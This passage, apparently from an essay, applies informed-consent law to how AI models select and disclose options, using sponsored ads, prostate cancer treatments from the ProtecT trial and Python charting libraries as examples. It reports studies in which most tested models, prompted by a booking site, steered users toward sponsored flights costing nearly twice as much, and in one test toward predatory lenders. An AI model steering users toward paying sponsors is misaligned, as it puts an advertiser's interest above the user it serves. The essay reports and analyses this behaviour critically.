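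Hall explains that the Restatement, unlike *Moore*, does not treat silence about a financial conflict as a breach of informed consent, though its notes mention a possible claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a doctor owes a patient. One difficulty is that consent suits mostly compensate physical injuries, and a hidden profit doesn't cause one. The Restatement does require truthful answers to a patient's relevant questions about the doctor, but this helps only patients who think to ask. LSU Law takes a stricter view of insurers' pressure to use cheaper treatments, saying that the doctor must discuss the money openly and never present a financial decision as a medical one.

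Assistants now raise the same problem. According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. But the company began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, on an annualized basis, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them.

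The main companies say they keep ads separate from answers. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads are labeled and do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the companies' public positions as of May. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot showed ads below the answer, Google could also place them within its AI Overviews in some markets, and Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads. In January OpenAI said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, but by August it was allowing some health and finance ads. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four rule changes since March.

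Even an ad that is separate from the answer changes the range of options a user sees. If an answer about back pain names exercise and painkillers, and an ad below it shows a mattress, the user has seen three options, including one that an advertiser paid to show.

Experiments suggest that assistants could steer users toward sponsors if the separation broke down. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site that encouraged them to favor certain airlines. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as a comparable one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. In another test, where the sponsors included predatory lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended such a lender in 71 percent of trials.

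A user may be able to counter this by asking for the alternatives. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral table of every flight, the rate fell to 1 percent. But that request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a request with only a cheapest-flight rule cut the rate to 2.4 percent, so the table may have added little. Most users also wouldn't think to ask for a table.

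Labels are a weak remedy, since most of Salvi's readers still chose a sponsored book when they could see the label. Fuller disclosure may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a notice that the chatbot was an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3. The study measured opinions about policy, and the same notice might have less effect on purchases.

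An answer with only one option deserves the most suspicion when that option earns a commission. The safest course is for the developer to withhold from the assistant which options earn one. A booking site that won't do this should at least have the assistant disclose which airlines it favors and why, and describe the cheaper flights with equal care.

### Dangerous options, and saying that something is missing

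Informed consent law gives little guidance on options that endanger other people, because the patient usually bears the risks he accepts. A man with rats in his apartment can accept a risk to himself but not to his neighbors, and some fumigants give off a gas that can seep through walls and kill people next door. Most of the danger comes from the instructions, so the assistant can name professional fumigation as an option without explaining how to do it. If naming an option would enable serious harm, the assistant should not name it.

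Should it say that it has left something out? Every answer omits countless things, and a notice about all of them would be useless. A notice is worth a sentence when the option would otherwise have belonged in the answer:

| Why the assistant leaves the option out | Should it say so? |
|---|---|
| The option doesn't suit this user | Only if she asks |
| She already knows about it | No |
| There is no time | Yes, once the danger has passed |
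| She asked for one answer | Yes, by offering the others on request |
| The details could harm other people | Yes, without the details |
| The company doesn't want it mentioned | Yes |

If the assistant tells a user that it has left out an option, she can look elsewhere. For this reason, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why. The notice carries some risk, because a person with bad intentions can learn from it that a dangerous method exists. The assistant can reduce that risk by describing the kind of help it won't give, such as instructions for using poison gas, without hinting at the method.

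An assistant should be clearest about limiting the options when it does so for business reasons. If a customer asks a store's chatbot for the best vacuum cleaner, the chatbot should say that it can compare only the models the store sells.

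## How would each standard set the range of a particular answer?

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he has localized prostate cancer, which hasn't spread to other parts of his body, and asks what he should do. Specialists offer several reasonable treatments, and his choice could affect him for the rest of his life.

### What the ProtecT trial found

The best evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial of 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 with prostate cancer detected after a blood test. Researchers randomly assigned the men to surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy with a few months of hormone therapy, or active monitoring, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer seems to be growing. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the results after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and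 colleagues, covers the side effects.

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Leaked stool at least weekly, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

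Surgery and radiotherapy halved the number of men whose cancer spread, but the differences in deaths from prostate cancer were small enough to be due to chance. A man who mainly fears the cancer spreading and a man who mainly wants to keep his sex life could read this table and make opposite choices.

The columns show what happened to men who started with each option, regardless of any treatment they had later. By the end, 61 percent of the monitoring group had received surgery or radiotherapy. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* instead grouped men by the treatment they received. After six years, 85 percent of men who had surgery reported erectile dysfunction, compared with 74 percent after radiotherapy and 53 percent of men still on monitoring. These groups are less comparable because many of the men chose their treatment, but the figures are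 closer to what a man considering a particular operation wants to know.

The trial is also old, and its doctors did not use modern MRI scans. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns against applying its monitoring figures directly to low-risk men under surveillance today. Over a third of the men in the trial turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk cancer. *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that in studies of low-risk men under surveillance, the cancer spread in fewer than 1.5 percent within ten years. An assistant that quoted the trial's 9.4 percent figure to a low-risk man would probably frighten him too much.

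Surgery still has side effects, though. *Patient‐reported outcomes* covers 6,265 low-risk patients enrolled between 2016 and 2023. After a year, patients under surveillance functioned about as well as before, while continence and sexual function had declined markedly in those who had surgery.

### Filtering the options

Eastham and colleagues wrote the guideline of the American Urological Association, which a panel amended in 2026. It sorts patients by risk, using the blood test, the biopsy and the stage of the tumor, and its recommendations can serve as the professional half of the filter-then-disclose rule:

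| Possible alternative | Low risk | Favorable intermediate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active surveillance | Preferred | Discuss | Not offered |
| Surgery | For selected patients | Discuss | Offer |
| Radiotherapy | For selected patients | Discuss | Offer, with hormone therapy |
| Ablation, which destroys tissue with heat, cold or other energy | Describe as investigational | Describe as investigational | Only in a clinical trial |
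| Watchful waiting, which treats symptoms if they appear | If he has few years to live | If he has few years to live | If he has few years to live and no symptoms |

British advice is similar. Under the national guideline, as summarized by the charity Prostate Cancer UK, doctors should not offer surveillance to patients in the two highest of five risk groups.

The man's message doesn't give his risk group, so the assistant can't finish narrowing down the options. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *McCulloch* that talking to a patient may lengthen or shorten the list of reasonable treatments. The assistant should ask for his risk group, but it can name the main options in the same message and say which ones depend on his answer.

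Ablation is harder to place because specialists disagree about it. A panel of American cancer specialists urges caution about focal therapy, which treats only part of the prostate, for newly diagnosed patients (Spratt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026, *NCCN Guidelines® Insights*). Yet a British trial of a decision aid presents focal therapy as one of four main options. NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, is considering recommendations on one form of ablation, high-intensity focused ultrasound. The assistant should therefore mention ablation in a sentence and say that good long-term comparisons are lacking. A developer should recheck the list when the guidelines change.

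### Three versions of the answer

Suppose the man replies that he is 61, otherwise healthy and at low risk. He also drives a bus. Watchful waiting now drops out, because he probably has many years to live. The standards mostly agree on what remains, but not on how much to say:

| Option | Professional | Reasonable person | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Recommend and explain | Recommend and explain | Explain how it would fit around his work |
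| Surgery | Name as a fallback | Give its main benefit and harms | Add how soon leakage starts |
| Radiotherapy | Name as a fallback | Give its main benefit and harms | Add when bowel problems appear |
| Ablation | Call it investigational | Describe the disagreement briefly | Describe the disagreement briefly |

The "fallback" entries reflect NICE's *Quality statement 2*, which recommends offering surveillance first to men at the lowest risk, with surgery or radiotherapy as possible alternatives if surveillance is unsuitable or they find it unacceptable. But a man can hardly decide whether surveillance is acceptable until he knows what the other treatments would do for him. The reasonable-person standard therefore calls for a fuller comparison at the start.

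The professional standard could also leave out side effects that matter to patients. Researchers often treat a difference between treatments as clinically relevant only if it exceeds a set number of points on a questionnaire. When Donovan and colleagues applied one such threshold to their seven-year results, only the difference in urine leakage between surgery and radiotherapy exceeded it. A doctor who relied on the threshold could leave out the effect on erections, although 30 percent of the monitoring group and 18 percent of the surgery group could still have intercourse. Donovan and colleagues chose not to set a threshold in their own analysis so that patients could judge for themselves.

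A bus driver can't stop whenever he needs a toilet, so the most useful incontinence figures for this man are those from the years when he is still driving. The ProtecT table shows that 12 percent of men leaked stool after radiotherapy, but that figure comes from year 12, when he will be 73 and probably retired. NICE gives earlier figures from the same trial. At six months, 19 in 100 men offered surgery had moderate to severe urinary incontinence, compared with 6 offered radiotherapy and 4 offered surveillance. Bowel incontinence more than once a week affected 5 in 100 men offered radiotherapy and 1 or 2 in the other groups, so surgery is the greater threat to his work while he is still driving.

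An assistant can tailor figures too closely to the person. Among men aged 65 or over in ProtecT, 5.9 percent of the monitoring group and 3.0 percent of the surgery group died of prostate cancer. These percentages represent 12 and 6 deaths, two other trials found no such effect of age, and Hamdy and colleagues advise caution. Although a 66-year-old would certainly find the difference significant, an assistant shouldn't present 5.9 percent as his personal risk.

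The assistant can, however, suggest asking about things that doctors may not raise. Hall reports that American courts seldom require surgeons to volunteer how often they have performed an operation, partly because it seems unrealistic to expect people to speak badly of themselves. The Restatement doesn't require doctors to volunteer the cost of treatment either, though they should make a reasonable effort to answer if the patient asks. If the man is considering surgery, the assistant can tell him to ask about both, without the awkwardness a surgeon might feel.

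Before it knows his risk group, the assistant's first answer might read:

> The main options are regular tests with treatment only if the cancer grows (active surveillance), surgery and radiotherapy. In a large trial, 2 or 3 men in 100 died of prostate cancer within about 15 years, whichever option they started with. The cancer spread in about 9 in 100 men who started with monitoring and 5 in 100 who started with treatment. Surgery caused the most urine leakage and sexual problems, and radiotherapy caused more bowel problems. Doctors usually recommend surveillance for low-risk cancer but not for high-risk cancer. Do you know your risk group? Newer treatments, such as ablation, have less evidence behind them. I can explain any of these.

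### Choosing a charting library

Suppose a shop owner learning the programming language Python asks which library (a package of ready-made code) to use for a bar chart of her monthly sales. Matplotlib, Seaborn, Plotly, Bokeh, Altair and plotnine can all draw one, and competent programmers use each of them.

The filter-then-disclose rule works badly here because all six libraries are reasonable, so an assistant that followed *McCulloch* literally would have to describe the advantages and drawbacks of each. The rule depends on every reasonable option being worth a patient's attention, which is much more plausible for cancer treatments than for charting libraries.

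Under the professional practice standard, naming one library would be enough. Most programmers would tell her to use whichever library they know best, and nobody would think them careless. A reasonable person might want two names, because Matplotlib is a common choice for a picture in a document, while Plotly makes charts that readers can click on in a web browser, and that difference could affect her choice.

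The subjective standard could shorten the list to one option again. If her sales figures are already in pandas, a library for handling tables of data, she can draw the chart with a pandas command that uses Matplotlib. In the cancer case, the man's job changed the details but removed no options. Here the assistant can leave out the other libraries with little risk, because she can switch in an hour if it guesses wrong.

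The assistant should name a third library only if doing so would save users more time, on average, than they spend considering it. If it saved ten minutes for one user in fifty, the average saving would be 12 seconds per user, which is roughly how long it takes to read about another library and consider whether it is relevant. The answer should be longer if the user is choosing a library for a product her company will maintain for ten years, or one that will protect customers' passwords.

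### A simple model of list length

The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that an option is the best one for this user, and list the options from the highest *p* to the lowest. Let *q(n)* be the chance that the user handles a list of *n* options well, meaning that she picks her best option if the list contains it. The value of the list is then the chance that she ends up with her best option:

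*V(n) = q(n) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)*

Suppose the first four options have chances of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06. The table compares a user for whom longer lists quickly become harder with one who copes better:

| Options listed | Chance the best is included | *q*, steep fall | Value | *q*, gentle fall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.93 | 0.698 |
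| 3 | 0.87 | 0.80 | **0.696** | 0.90 | 0.783 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.605 | 0.86 | **0.800** |

Three is the best number of options for the first user, and four is best for the second. Adding a fourth option raises the chance of including the best one by about 7 percent, from 0.87 to 0.93, so it is worth adding only if *q* falls by a smaller percentage. For the first user, *q* would have to stay above about 0.75. Experiments on choice overload found an average effect close to zero, which is some reason to expect *q* to fall only slightly, but they didn't measure *q* for answers like these.

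Adding a second option makes far more difference than adding a third. If a developer isn't sure how steep the fall is, a list of two or three options disadvantages the first user only slightly, while a list of one disadvantages both users a lot.

In this model, knowing more about the user can also shorten the list. Once the assistant knows that the shop owner uses pandas, the first option might have a chance of 0.92 and the second 0.04. With the steep fall, one option is then worth 0.874 and two together are worth 0.864.

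### What the model misses

The model assumes that choosing the best option is equally valuable whichever option it is. Suppose instead that the fourth option has a 0.02 chance of being the best, but choosing it when it is would prevent a fire, which is worth 50 times as much as getting any of the others right. If we multiply each chance by its value, the three ordinary options are still worth 0.696 to the first user, while the list of four is worth 0.65 × (0.87 + 0.02 × 50), or about 1.22. The answer should therefore include the rare option, probably first, even though it makes the list considerably harder to handle.

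Missing the best option also matters less when the next best is nearly as good, and the model doesn't account for this. The shop owner loses almost nothing if she uses her second-best library, which is another reason to keep the answer about charts short.

An assistant that counts near-duplicates separately can also wrongly leave out all of them. For low-risk men who choose radiotherapy, Eastham and colleagues treat short courses of external radiation, permanent radioactive seeds and temporary implants as equivalent. Suppose surveillance has a 0.50 chance of being best for a man, surgery 0.25 and radiotherapy 0.24. Using the steep fall, adding radiotherapy as a single option raises the value of the list from 0.675 to 0.792. But if the assistant counts the three kinds separately, each has a chance of 0.08, and adding the first lowers the value to 0.664. Under the model, the assistant would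 then leave out radiotherapy altogether. The assistant therefore needs to group similar options before counting them, and it can describe the different kinds if the man shows an interest in radiotherapy.

Finally, the model assumes that users get the whole answer at once. With two-step disclosure, a fourth option adds one line instead of a paragraph, so *q* should fall more slowly. An assistant may be able to make the first user's case more like the second's by shortening the descriptions, without removing any options.

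### Testing a range on users

The British trial mentioned above will test a set of options on real patients. BiotechHunter's *BeSpoke Decision Support for Patients With Newly Diagnosed Localised Prostate Cancer* lists a planned enrollment of 346 men. Some will use an online aid that compares surveillance, focal therapy, surgery and radiotherapy, estimates each man's results and helps him work out what he values. The others will get standard material, including a Prostate Cancer UK booklet. According to Syfrah, men can join only if at least two of the four options suit them, which makes sense because men with fewer suitable options have no choice to make.

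The trial changes several things at once, so it can't show how many options an answer should contain. A developer could find out by estimating *p* and *q* separately. For the chart question, it would first let a few hundred users try all six libraries on their own data and record which one each preferred. The shares preferring each library estimate *p*. It would then randomly assign other users a list of one, two, three or six libraries, let them choose, and then have them try the rest. Among users whose list included their favorite, the share who had chosen it estimates *q* for that list length.

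Such a test needs the fewest people where the answer matters most. If the steep figures in the table were correct, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to show that two options are better than one (0.675 against 0.475). Showing that three are better than two (0.696 against 0.675) would take about 7,700 in each group, and a developer could reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth testing for.

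It would be wrong to run the same experiment on men with cancer, because some would have to choose without hearing about a reasonable treatment. The developer could ask healthy men to imagine the diagnosis, though they may react differently from patients. With real patients, every version should name all the reasonable options and vary only the order and detail. Eastham and colleagues report that patients in trials of shared decision-making knew more, had more realistic expectations, took a more active part in their care and more often chose in line with their own preferences. All four outcomes would be useful to measure.

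The filter needs a separate test that changes only the risk group in the man's question. The assistant should put surveillance first when the risk is low, explain why it is usually unsuitable when the risk is high, and ask for the risk group if the question doesn't give it.

None of these tests would reveal an option the developer never thought of. To find such options, the developer could ask users some weeks after their decision whether they have since heard of any they wish the assistant had mentioned. If the bus driver and a dozen other men all name the same treatment, specialists should consider whether it belongs in the answer.
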